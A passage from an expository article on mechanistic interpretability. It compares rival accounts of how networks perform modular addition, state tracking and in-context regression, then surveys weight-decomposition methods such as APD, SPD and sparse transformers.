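Students learn to approximate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Here each neuron supplies one rectangle. Five neurons are enough to see it work. Take the inputs 3 and 5 on the 12-hour clock, and the candidate answer 8:

| Phase | Activation | Weight to 8 | Product |
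|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 72° | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 144° | 0 | −0.98 | 0 |
| 216° | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 288° | 0.67 | −0.10 | −0.07 |

The products add up to 0.54. Each rectangle is $2\pi/5$ wide, so the total area is 0.68, close to the exact value of 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.58 for candidate 7 and 0.60 for candidate 9, so 8 has the highest score. No neuron computes anything like "the sum is 8". A label for the fourth neuron based on the inputs that activate it most would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the layer depends on the even spacing of the phases.

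In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the same doubled phases and even spacing in two-layer networks with $p = 23$. They describe the layer as a majority vote in which each neuron's signal is noisy but the noise cancels out. In their view, earlier work had established what single neurons do but had not fully explained how the neurons combine into a solution.

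Yip and colleagues used the integral to put an upper limit on the layer's error from its weights alone, without running it on every pair of inputs. In their main network, the approximation was off by 3% to 5% of the integral's typical size, while the guaranteed limits were 48% to 70%. The researchers attribute these loose limits to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors cancel. The limits still guarantee that the error is smaller than the integral's typical size.

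Not every network showed this pattern. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron. Only 54 of those 100 also passed the researchers' test for evenly spaced phases.

Their account also solved a puzzle about the main network. It had fixed attention and should have been a Pizza, yet the Clock formula fitted its scores better, explaining 98% of the variance against 86%. The reason turned out to be a second, weaker wave in each neuron, at twice its main frequency. This adds a term proportional to

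$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$.

When the inputs are nearly opposite, $\cos w(a-b)$ is close to −1, so the extra term raises the right answer's score where Pizza's score is weakest. When the inputs are close together, the term lowers a score that was already high. This makes the right answer's score more even across inputs, so the output pattern looks like Clock's. This network can't multiply in its attention layer, but a researcher who looked only at the output pattern would have concluded that it does.

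### The case for a single algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one procedure. For example, with the numbers on a 12-hour clock, a circle at frequency 4 places 2, 5, 8 and 11 at the same point, so it can only narrow the answer to this group. A circle at frequency 3 places 0, 4 and 8 at the same point, and only 8 is in both groups. Mathematicians call this method the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers.

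A prime such as 59 has no factors except 1 and itself, so its circles don't divide the numbers into exact groups. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate groups instead. Each neuron is active for numbers that lie near each other on its circle, and the groups from several circles overlap only at the answer.

They tested this on networks with one to four layers, including transformers with fixed and with ordinary attention. Replacing neurons with fitted sine waves usually left accuracy unchanged, though deeper transformers also needed waves in $a+b$. The theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of $p$, and it did in all three types of network they measured. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks more often used the frequencies that produce exact groups.

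McCracken and colleagues explicitly make this claim at a broader level than earlier researchers, who they say used "algorithm" for what a circuit does at one frequency. McCracken and colleagues use the word for the strategy of the whole network, which they compare to a standard graph-search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. They still call the Pizza and Clock circuits "very different", so their claim and that of Zhong and colleagues can both be true.

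The coarser description, however, doesn't explain how the network adds the angles, which was the original question. Under its central theorem, first-layer neurons are active on approximate groups, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any sine-wave neuron satisfies the theorem. Most of the shared algorithm follows from knowing that the variables are sines and cosines at several frequencies and that the network adds up the scores. Sun and Toneva describe a general version of this trade-off, in which an interpretation that compresses more also fits more implementations.

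### Does Clock occur at all?

Several of the same researchers later made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), concluding that Clock is theoretically possible but "does not occur naturally in practice". This contradicts Zhong and colleagues at the same level of description, so one side must be wrong about what the networks do.

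They looked at the weighted sums that enter the hidden layer, before the ReLUs. In nearly all the networks they studied, each neuron's sum has the form

$\cos(wa + \phi^L) + \cos(wb + \phi^R)$,

with one phase for each input. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the sums depend only on $E_a + E_b$. Plotted together, they fill a disc, which is Pizza's midpoint. If the phases are independent, the sums keep the positions of $a$ and $b$ separate and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Clock predicts a circle, because attention would already have added the angles, and neither case produces one.

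Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues released. In both, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variance in the group of neurons they plotted, and both plots showed the disc. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. By a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the results for ordinary and fixed attention were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart. The results for ordinary attention were at least 0.17 from those for a design that forms the torus and receives the two vectors side by side instead of adding them.

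Their sine waves are compatible with the quadratic formulas of Nanda and colleagues, which describe activations after the ReLU. A ReLU adds a doubled frequency to a plain wave, and Yip and colleagues' integral relies on this effect. The 2023 finding that the hidden layer contains $\cos w(a+b)$ therefore still stands, but the later claim that attention computes it is in doubt.

The torus also weakens distance irrelevance, one of the measurements that had supported Clock. A high value is still good evidence against Pizza, but it is poor evidence for Clock. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if a ReLU network has independent phases and each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, its probability of adding correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Averaging over independent phases also removes Pizza's scale factor, which leaves scores proportional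 to $\cos w(a+b-c)$, exactly as in Clock. Such a network would therefore have a distance irrelevance close to 1 without any attention. Zhong and colleagues had seen very high values in networks that receive the vectors side by side, but left them for later work.

The difference in gradient symmetricity is harder to explain away. A network that used only $E_a + E_b$ would score 100%, and Zhong and colleagues' Clock scored 33%. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the measure over every combination of inputs and answer, the ranges for ordinary and fixed attention overlapped, but the distance between the two distributions was 0.77. They report that in networks with ordinary attention, some neurons receive an extra term that depends on $a+b$, which they interpret as attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. This nonlinearity would supply a small amount of the multiplication that Clock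 requires.

One explanation is that the two kinds of network have almost the same activations on ordinary inputs but respond differently when someone changes an embedding, because the change also alters ordinary attention shares but not fixed ones. If so, whether they run the same algorithm depends on the purpose of the comparison, as it did with the two formulas for $\max(a,b)$.

### A disagreement of fact and of grain

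The dispute with McCracken and colleagues is about the level of description, and it is resolved once everyone specifies whether "algorithm" means the network's overall strategy or its method of adding two angles. The dispute with Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues is mainly factual. They have strong evidence that ordinary attention does not add the angles before the hidden layer, at least not in the way Zhong and colleagues described. Their evidence that ordinary and fixed attention implement the same algorithm is weaker, because they still differ on one of the two original measures and attention does contribute something.

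A more direct test would be to freeze the attention shares of a supposed Clock at their average values. If the network multiplies in its attention layer, its accuracy should fall sharply. If attention only makes small corrections, the network should still get most answers right.

Newer papers haven't settled on one account. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites Clock and Pizza as evidence that a task can have several algorithmic solutions, but also credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* still uses Zhong and colleagues' distance measure to check for Pizza. Its networks range from 0.976 to 0.990 on that measure, and adding Pizza terms to the Clock formula improves the fit by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza scores. These results rule out Pizza's scores but don't establish how the networks add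 the angles.

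## How variables change across layers and over time

In a network with several layers, researchers can also check which layer each variable first appears in, which can distinguish algorithms that give the same final answer. Suppose the maximum-of-four network can do one round of comparisons per layer. The procedure that compares two pairs at once, $\max(\max(a,b), \max(c,d))$, takes two layers, while procedures that bring in one number at a time take three. If the overall maximum is present after the second layer, researchers can rule out the slower procedures.

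### Keeping track of a shuffle

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on lists of 100 permutations, each an instruction for rearranging three or five objects. After every instruction, the model had to give the current order. Before looking inside the models, the researchers wrote down four algorithms that a transformer might use and worked out what results probes and interventions should give for each. They call each expected pattern of results a signature.

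Four instructions reorder the objects ABC: swap the first two, swap the last two, swap the first two, swap the last two. A sequential algorithm carries them out one by one, going through BAC, BCA and CBA to reach CAB. An associative algorithm first combines the instructions in pairs. Each pair amounts to "move the first object to the end", and doing that twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB.

Combining instructions is much faster, because the stretch of the list that the model has dealt with can double at every layer:

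| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest list solved, sequential | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Longest list solved, associative | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 128 |

The associative algorithm needs seven layers for a list of 100 instructions, while the sequential one needs 99. A parallel algorithm would solve lists of any length in the same number of layers, and one exists for three objects.

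The fourth candidate, the parity-associative algorithm, first finds the parity of the final order. Every permutation is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. A model can find the parity by counting the odd instructions, which takes only a few layers however long the list is. The example has four swaps, an even number, so the answer must be ABC, BCA or CAB. The model then uses an associative method to choose among these three orders.

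A probe for the order of the objects can't distinguish the associative algorithm from the parity-associative one, since its accuracy should rise exponentially with depth in both. A probe for parity can, because it should succeed within a few layers if the model uses the parity-associative algorithm, even on lists that the model hasn't yet solved.

Li and colleagues changed the first instruction in a list, then restored the original activations at one layer, from the first position up to a chosen one. As the effect of the first instruction moves to later positions, they have to restore more positions to recover the original answer. This number should grow by one per layer in the sequential algorithm and double with each layer in the associative one. In the parity-associative algorithm, restoring activations in the middle layers should sometimes recover everything about the answer except its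 parity.

The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative signature and the other the parity-associative signature. Probes and interventions always agreed on which group a model belonged to. In the parity group, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct order of three objects a probability of one third, as expected if only the parity is available. These models also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd instructions. Li and colleagues found no such heads in the associative group. They found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithm, even on three objects.

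Associative models were generally more accurate than parity models on lists longer than those in training. In parity models, accuracy on the full order dropped sharply at shorter lengths than accuracy on parity did, so on a long list a model could get the parity right but the order wrong.

A model's design and starting weights affected which algorithm it learned more than its size did. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two algorithms, and sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed which one a model learned. Pythia models pretrained on text tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those that started from random weights tended to learn the parity version. Li and colleagues could also steer the result by choosing what to train a model on first. Models first trained to predict parity learned the parity version, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise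 have learned the associative algorithm. Training first on artificial documents in which some permutations tended to occur together led models to the associative algorithm, while training first on documents of random permutations had no effect.

### Linear regression in a prompt

A language model can often learn a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers study a simple case of this, linear regression. The prompt contains input-output pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where each output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input. The coefficients in that sum are new in every prompt, and the model must predict the output for a new input. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) showed that transformers learn to do this almost as well as least squares, the standard method for finding the coefficients. But many algorithms reach the least-squares answer,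 so accurate predictions don't show which one the model uses.

One candidate is gradient descent, which starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can carry out one step. If all the coefficients start at zero, one step leads to this prediction for a new input $x$:

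$\displaystyle \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i \cdot x)\, y_i$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $\eta$ is the step size. The expression has the same form as an attention head's output, with $x_i \cdot x$ as the share of attention and $y_i$ as the information the head moves. The match is exact only for linear attention, a simplified design in which the shares don't have to sum to one.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind, its predictions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent, even on inputs outside the training range. Deeper networks did better than gradient descent with one step per layer, and matched a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each layer. The match with gradient descent was weaker in networks with ordinary attention.

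In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued for a faster kind of algorithm, with an iterative version of Newton's method as their main candidate. Least squares requires dividing by a quantity computed from the inputs, or inverting a matrix if each input has several numbers. The iterative method repeatedly improves an estimate of that inverse.

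Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), so the correct coefficient is 3. Least squares divides $1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 6 = 15$ by $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. Gradient descent, with a step size of 0.1, updates its estimate $w$ of the coefficient directly. Newton's method updates an estimate $m$ of $1/5$ and multiplies it by 15:

$w_{k+1} = w_k - 0.1\,(5w_k - 15)$

$m_{k+1} = 2m_k - 5m_k^2$, with $w_k = 15m_k$

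| Step | Gradient descent | Error | Newton's method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.625 | 0.375 | 2.8125 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 2.8125 | 0.1875 | 2.9883 | 0.0117 |
| 4 | 2.9063 | 0.0938 | 2.99995 | 0.00005 |

Gradient descent halves the error at each step. Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the correct answer, because $1 - 5m_{k+1} = (1 - 5m_k)^2$. Gradient descent needs 15 steps to get as close as Newton's method does in four.

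With only one coefficient, gradient descent could reach the answer immediately with a step size of 0.2. With many coefficients, a step size that suits one direction may be far too large or too small for another. The problem is worse if the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Newton's method works far better than gradient descent in that case.

### Comparing the layers with the steps

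Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with ordinary attention on problems with 20 coefficients. They then froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each layer to find that layer's estimate of the answer. For each layer, they looked for the number of steps at which each algorithm's errors most resembled the layer's.

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The overall similarity scores were close, at 0.991 for Newton's method and 0.957 for gradient descent, so the growth from layer to layer is the stronger evidence. An LSTM, an older kind of network for sequences, was trained as a comparison. Its estimates didn't improve from layer to layer, which suggests that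 the new readouts alone were not producing the improvement.

When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method.

Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that takes into account how the slope of the error changes. They don't claim that it runs Newton's method, because BFGS, another fast method, also advanced in step with the layers. They proved that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can run $k$ Newton iterations. But a 12-layer model built that way would run only four iterations, and the trained model matched about 21, so it must work in some other way.

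The speed of convergence doesn't clearly separate the two accounts either. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, von Oswald, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proves that GD++ can also converge at a second-order rate. At each layer, GD++ shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are largest, so a single step size soon suits every direction. Fu and colleagues regard this result as support for their view, since GD++ approximates the inverse without computing it explicitly.

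In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) extracted an update rule from the weights of networks with linear attention. The rule reproduced the activations at every layer almost exactly. When there is one output to predict, the rule is GD++, but Lutz and colleagues think it is closer to a Newton-type method and gave it a new name. For these simplified networks, both sides accept the equation and now disagree mostly about what to call it.

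Transformers with ordinary attention are less well understood. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, found that adding layers eventually stopped helping, and models with 32 and 64 layers differed very little. The deepest models' squared error levelled off at about $10^{-8}$, around a million times worse than gradient descent can achieve. Fu and colleagues had seen a similar slowdown in later layers and suggested that training does little to make a model more precise once its error is tiny.

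Liu and colleagues also report a result that this explanation doesn't cover. When they made the outputs in the prompt ten times larger, a 12-layer transformer's squared error rose by a factor of $10^8$. For gradient descent that starts at zero and takes a fixed number of steps, it would rise by a factor of 100, because every estimate becomes ten times larger. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) also reports that transformers agreed less with least squares on prompts designed to push the prediction far outside the usual range.

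Liu and colleagues conclude that standard transformers don't learn standard numerical algorithms. The layer-by-layer results can still be right about the problems on which the models were trained, since a model could approximate a second-order method on those problems and do something quite different on others. It is also unclear how much any of this applies to large language models learning from ordinary text. Fu and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues, who argue that real language models don't learn from prompts by gradient descent.

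### How rats decide which sounds matter

Neuroscientists have had a similar problem with brains. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained rats to listen to 1.3 seconds of randomly timed sound pulses. Each pulse came from the left or right and had a high or low pitch. A cue indicated whether the rat should judge by location or by pitch, so the same sounds could require opposite responses.

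Mante and colleagues had earlier given monkeys a visual version of the task and recorded activity in the frontal cortex. They found signals for both features, even when only one was relevant, and a direction in the neural activity that tracked the animal's choice. Pagan and colleagues found the same variables in rats. These recordings show that the irrelevant feature reaches the region, but not how the brain makes it affect the choice less than the relevant one does.

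Pagan and colleagues assume that the position along the choice direction stores the evidence so far, and stays put between pulses. A pulse pushes the neural activity in some direction, $\mathbf{i}$. The activity then settles back onto the choice line, having moved along it by $\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{i}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ describes how the circuit converts a push into lasting movement. For a pulse to count more when its feature is relevant, this product has to be larger in that context. With bars for averages over the two contexts and $\Delta$ for differences between them, the change is

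$\Delta(\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{i}) = \bar{\mathbf{s}} \cdot \Delta\mathbf{i} + \Delta\mathbf{s} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{i}}$.

So either the input changes or the circuit's dynamics do. The input can change along the choice direction or at right angles to it, which makes three mechanisms in all, and a brain can mix them. In this made-up example, a relevant pulse ends up counting twice as much as an irrelevant one under each mechanism:

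| What changes between contexts | Movement at once (relevant, irrelevant) | Movement after settling (relevant, irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|
| Input along the choice direction | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Input at right angles to it | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| The circuit's dynamics | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Mante and colleagues had trained artificial networks on the task, found that the networks changed their dynamics, and suggested that the brain does the same. Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and found that most relied mainly on this mechanism. But they also used the equation to build networks with any mixture of the three mechanisms. All of these networks reproduced the earlier recordings about equally well, because the analyses of those recordings averaged over many trials with similar sounds, which blurred the response to each pulse.

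Because the pulses were randomly timed, the researchers could estimate the response to a single pulse and how the difference between contexts developed afterwards. An immediate difference points to a change in the input along the choice direction, and a gradual one to one of the other two mechanisms. The researchers applied this analysis to recordings from seven rats, all of which performed the task well. The results varied widely between rats, and even between location and pitch in the same rat.

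They also tested a prediction about behaviour. If the difference develops slowly, an early pulse has time to count more when it is relevant, but a pulse just before the decision does not. Rats with more gradual neural responses should therefore show a smaller effect of context on late pulses than on early ones. The neural and behavioural measures were correlated ($r = -0.73$, negative because one slope should rise as the other falls), even though each was calculated from pulses in a different half of the sounds. But the researchers still can't distinguish a change in the dynamics from a change in the input at right angles to the choice direction, because both develop gradually and nobody can observe $\mathbf{s}$ directly.

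### Algorithms missing from the comparison

Pagan and colleagues' equation covers every network that satisfies their assumptions, which is an unusual advantage. Different circuits can still produce the same mixture of mechanisms, and more mechanisms are possible if the assumptions fail. Another study found that the choice direction in monkeys' parietal cortex rotates between contexts, which adds a fourth mechanism.

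In language models, researchers usually have to come up with the candidate algorithms themselves, and a signature can only distinguish between the ones they compare. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm. If they had probed only for the order of the objects and considered only the other three algorithms, both groups of models would have looked associative. They also stress that matching a signature is necessary but not sufficient. They leave open exactly how the parity models combine the rest of the information, and the representations differ between training runs.

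The regression debate had a similar gap. Gradient descent and Newton's method both improve an answer step by step, but a direct formula also solves the simplest version of the problem, fitting a line to points. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that small trained transformers mainly use this formula and do the division with layer normalisation, a standard rescaling operation, although one training run may be an exception. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), gradient descent needed about four steps to match a trained model that probably has too few layers to perform that many.

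Vladymyrov and colleagues found another algorithm that was not on the list of candidates when they gave each prompt a different amount of random noise. Networks with linear attention did better than GD++ and several standard methods. The researchers analysed each layer's update and found that the networks rescale their estimates according to the noise and carry over part of earlier adjustments, similar to momentum in optimization. Comparing the networks only with gradient descent and Newton's method could have shown that neither fitted, but would not have revealed which algorithm the networks used instead.

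## Reading the steps from the weights

Lutz and colleagues did not need a list of candidate algorithms for their networks with linear attention, because they could work out the update rule from the weights. Weights are the natural place to look for steps because they determine what a network computes on every input, whereas activations show only what it computed on the inputs tested.

Suppose a researcher runs the toy distance network, with its neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, only on inputs where $a$ is larger. The second neuron is always 0 and the output is always $a - b$, so the network appears to simply subtract $b$ from $a$. The weights show that it will output $b - a$ instead when $b$ is larger.

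Larger networks are much harder to read this way, for two reasons. First, they are nonlinear. A weight leading into a ReLU neuron makes no difference while the neuron stays at 0, so the effect of a weight matrix depends on which neurons are active, and 50 neurons have about a quadrillion possible on-off patterns. Second, one matrix takes part in many computations at once. A weight of 5 could be the sum of 2 for one computation and 3 for another, or of 6 and −1, and the split can't be read from the matrix.

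Olah's method avoids this problem by finding the features first and then reading the weights between them. This works only if those features are the ones the network uses in its computation.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that they often won't be. Their target is any method that breaks up the activations of one layer in isolation, as an ordinary sparse autoencoder does. Such a method finds whatever best explains the statistics of the activations. Some of those statistics come from the data, and the network may make no use of them. They give four examples:

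- A model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, which in the data always lie on a complicated curve. The model treats them as unrelated. Anyone who studies its activations will still find the curve.
- A model approximates a curve with 100 directions, finely where precision matters and coarsely elsewhere. A sparse autoencoder with 500 entries cuts the same curve into 500 pieces, most of which match nothing in the model.
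- A model stores colour and shape, and later layers read each one separately. An autoencoder with four entries will learn "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle", because then only one entry is active at a time instead of two.
- Ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer reads only one weighted sum of them. The ten-dimensional space has nine other directions, which are by-products, and nothing in the activations marks the one that counts.

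The last example resembles the modular addition networks, in which each neuron supplied one rectangle and only the total mattered.

*LessWrong* readers offered several good replies. One said that a layer's activations hold everything the model needs for its prediction, so they are a sensible place to start, and that researchers can intervene on a feature to check whether the model uses it. Another said that the mismatch may not matter much, because "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so adding up their effects should give the effect of red. This reader added that people would learn a lot from knowing that a model represents redness at all. A third pointed out that someone who knew every weight of a classifier that separates A from B, but not what A and B are, could still have no idea whether it is safe.

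One of the two authors answered that the same defence would justify using raw neurons, which also contain all the model's features in some combination. The task is to work out which combinations the model uses, which requires information about later layers. But the author also agreed that the argument isn't decisive, which is why the title includes "may be".

The second reply seems right about variables but weaker about steps. If a model stored ten yes-or-no properties separately, an autoencoder that learned their combinations would need 1,024 entries instead of 20. Even if every label were accurate, a step that uses a single property would appear as hundreds of connections. There is also some evidence that good labels are easy to get. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that the usual automatic scores can't be used to distinguish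 a trained model's features from a random one's.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Chughtai and Bushnaq wrote at Apollo Research, where their colleagues were already trying to break up the weights directly. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, call their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, $\theta$, and looks for components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each a list of the same length, that add up to it. Training adjusts the components to reduce three penalties:

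1. **Faithfulness.** The squared difference between $\theta$ and $\sum_c P_c$ should be small, so that the components really are parts of this network.
2. **Minimality.** For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the top $k$ components, and penalises any change in the output.
3. **Simplicity.** Each component should involve few layers and have low rank. A matrix of rank one is the simplest kind, because it reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output.

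To find out whether this works, Braun and colleagues needed networks with a known answer. One of them squeezes five inputs through two numbers and then tries to recover them:

$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$

Each input has its own column in $W$, and training often spreads the columns evenly around a circle, 72° apart. If the columns have length 1 and only the first input is on, $W^\top W x$ is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). Adding $b = -0.31$ to every output and applying the ReLU gives (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). Deleting every column except the first gives exactly the same result, so the other four columns had no effect on the output for this input. The right decomposition therefore has five components, one per column. Standard matrix methods such as singular value decomposition can't find it, because they produce at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

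APD found the five components, which pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short. It also did well on a network that computes $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Each function is spread over several neurons and each neuron helps compute several functions, so labelling neurons would explain this network poorly. APD recovered one component per function, though some components also contained part of a second function. It made more of these errors when the neurons were split between two layers.

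The method was expensive, since every component is as large as the whole network, and it worked only if researchers chose $k$ well.

### Random deletions

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, which take far less memory:

$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$

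It also drops the fixed $k$. A small extra network learns to predict each piece's "causal importance" $g_c$, from 0 (removable on this input) to 1 (needed). SPD then multiplies each piece by

$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$,

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A needed piece stays as it is, while a removable one may end up anywhere between fully off and fully on. The objective penalises four things: a gap between $W$ and the sum of the pieces, a change in the output under random multipliers, the same change when only one layer is randomised at a time, and the total importance, $\sum_c |g_c|^p$. The last penalty prevents the method from simply declaring everything important.

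Random multipliers matter because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose three pieces contribute 7, 5 and −5 to an output of 7. Deleting the last two together changes nothing, so they look unimportant, but deleting only one of them gives 2 or 12. If each piece treated as unimportant is scaled by its own random multiplier, the output is almost never 7 unless the last two are both treated as important.

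The random multipliers also rule out a lookup table, which would have one piece for every training example, chosen to give the right output on that example, plus a leftover piece to make the sum correct. With only the piece for the current example switched on, the lookup table would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly but explain nothing. It fails when the multipliers leave the supposedly irrelevant pieces partly on.

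SPD recovered the five columns with lengths correct to within 1% on average, and did well on the other toy networks, including some on which APD had failed. The two methods gave different results for one toy network, which had 100 functions and 50 neurons. Both split the weights leading into the neurons by function. APD also split the outgoing weights by function, but SPD found 50 pieces there that were all in use together, and so belonged to one block that passes everything on. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because of a badly chosen $k$.

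The designers built this toy network to have a known solution, but they admit that they were originally unsure which answer about the parts of one matrix was correct.

### A small language model

In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which first applied the method to a full language model. They split 24 of the matrices in a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters into 38,912 rank-one pieces. Only about 10,000 of these had any effect, and processing a typical token required 205 of them.

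Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for the most damaging multipliers as well as using random ones. It also penalises pieces for being important too often, which makes a piece less likely to combine unrelated jobs. When the researchers made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use hardly changed. On the same model, the dictionaries of activation-based methods kept growing by dividing features more and more finely.

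The pieces can cross the boundaries between neurons or attention heads, whereas Cammarata, also at Goodfire, would keep neurons as the units. Crossing these boundaries helps in analysing attention. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token, and researchers usually attribute previous-token attention to that head. Here, a single pair of pieces produced it across several heads of one layer. Removing the interaction between the two pieces destroyed attention to recent tokens in all of those heads.

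The most useful example for judging explanations is "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that could make this prediction, first with all other pieces switched off, then with random and adversarial multipliers on the others:

| Explanation | Others off | Others set at random | Others set adversarially |
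|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece version is easy to follow. Four pieces carry something like "female" from "princess" to the next position, through attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". This version gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, and it would be a success by the standards of much circuit research. But it leaves out the parts that suppress other predictions, so it fails badly when an adversary chooses which of those parts stay on. Using random multipliers alone led to a set of 14 pieces that failed just as badly.

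Bushnaq and colleagues favour the set of 150 over the set of 6, but they don't think an explanation should survive every possible attack, because an adversary can add up tiny effects that no ordinary input would produce. Their own decomposition doesn't survive every attack, since the model's predictions changed moderately after 20 steps of adversarial search and were unrecognisable after 320. They have no firm rule for how much robustness to demand, and suggest asking which deletions someone would realistically want to make.

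Even the 150 pieces are not yet an algorithm, because the connections in the diagram measure how strongly one piece influenced another on this prompt but don't specify the function that turns one into the other. Nobody could compute the answer from the diagram without running the model. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the nonlinear steps for later work. They have split the weights into readable parts, which is more than a list of variables, but have not yet written down how the parts combine at the neurons.

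The model was also less accurate with only the important pieces switched on. Its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

The researchers also tried a version of Marr's test by using their findings to reprogram the model. They found a part that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output so that the model completed them with a surprised "o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. The researchers also concede that they picked a favourable case.

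The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* nevertheless describes the approach as more or less ready for larger models. The main obstacle may be the amount of computation it requires. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose decomposing only the parts of a network that handle chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component.

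### Training networks with few weights

Another option is to train a network whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places or take part in many computations.

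They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they removed as many parts as possible, freezing each one at its average value, while keeping the loss below a fixed target. The circuits that remained had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

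The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. An early MLP layer computes two variables from the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first variable to decide where to attend and the second as the information to copy:

| String opens with | "Is a quotation mark" | "Which kind" | Copied to the end | Prediction |
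|---|---|---|---|---|
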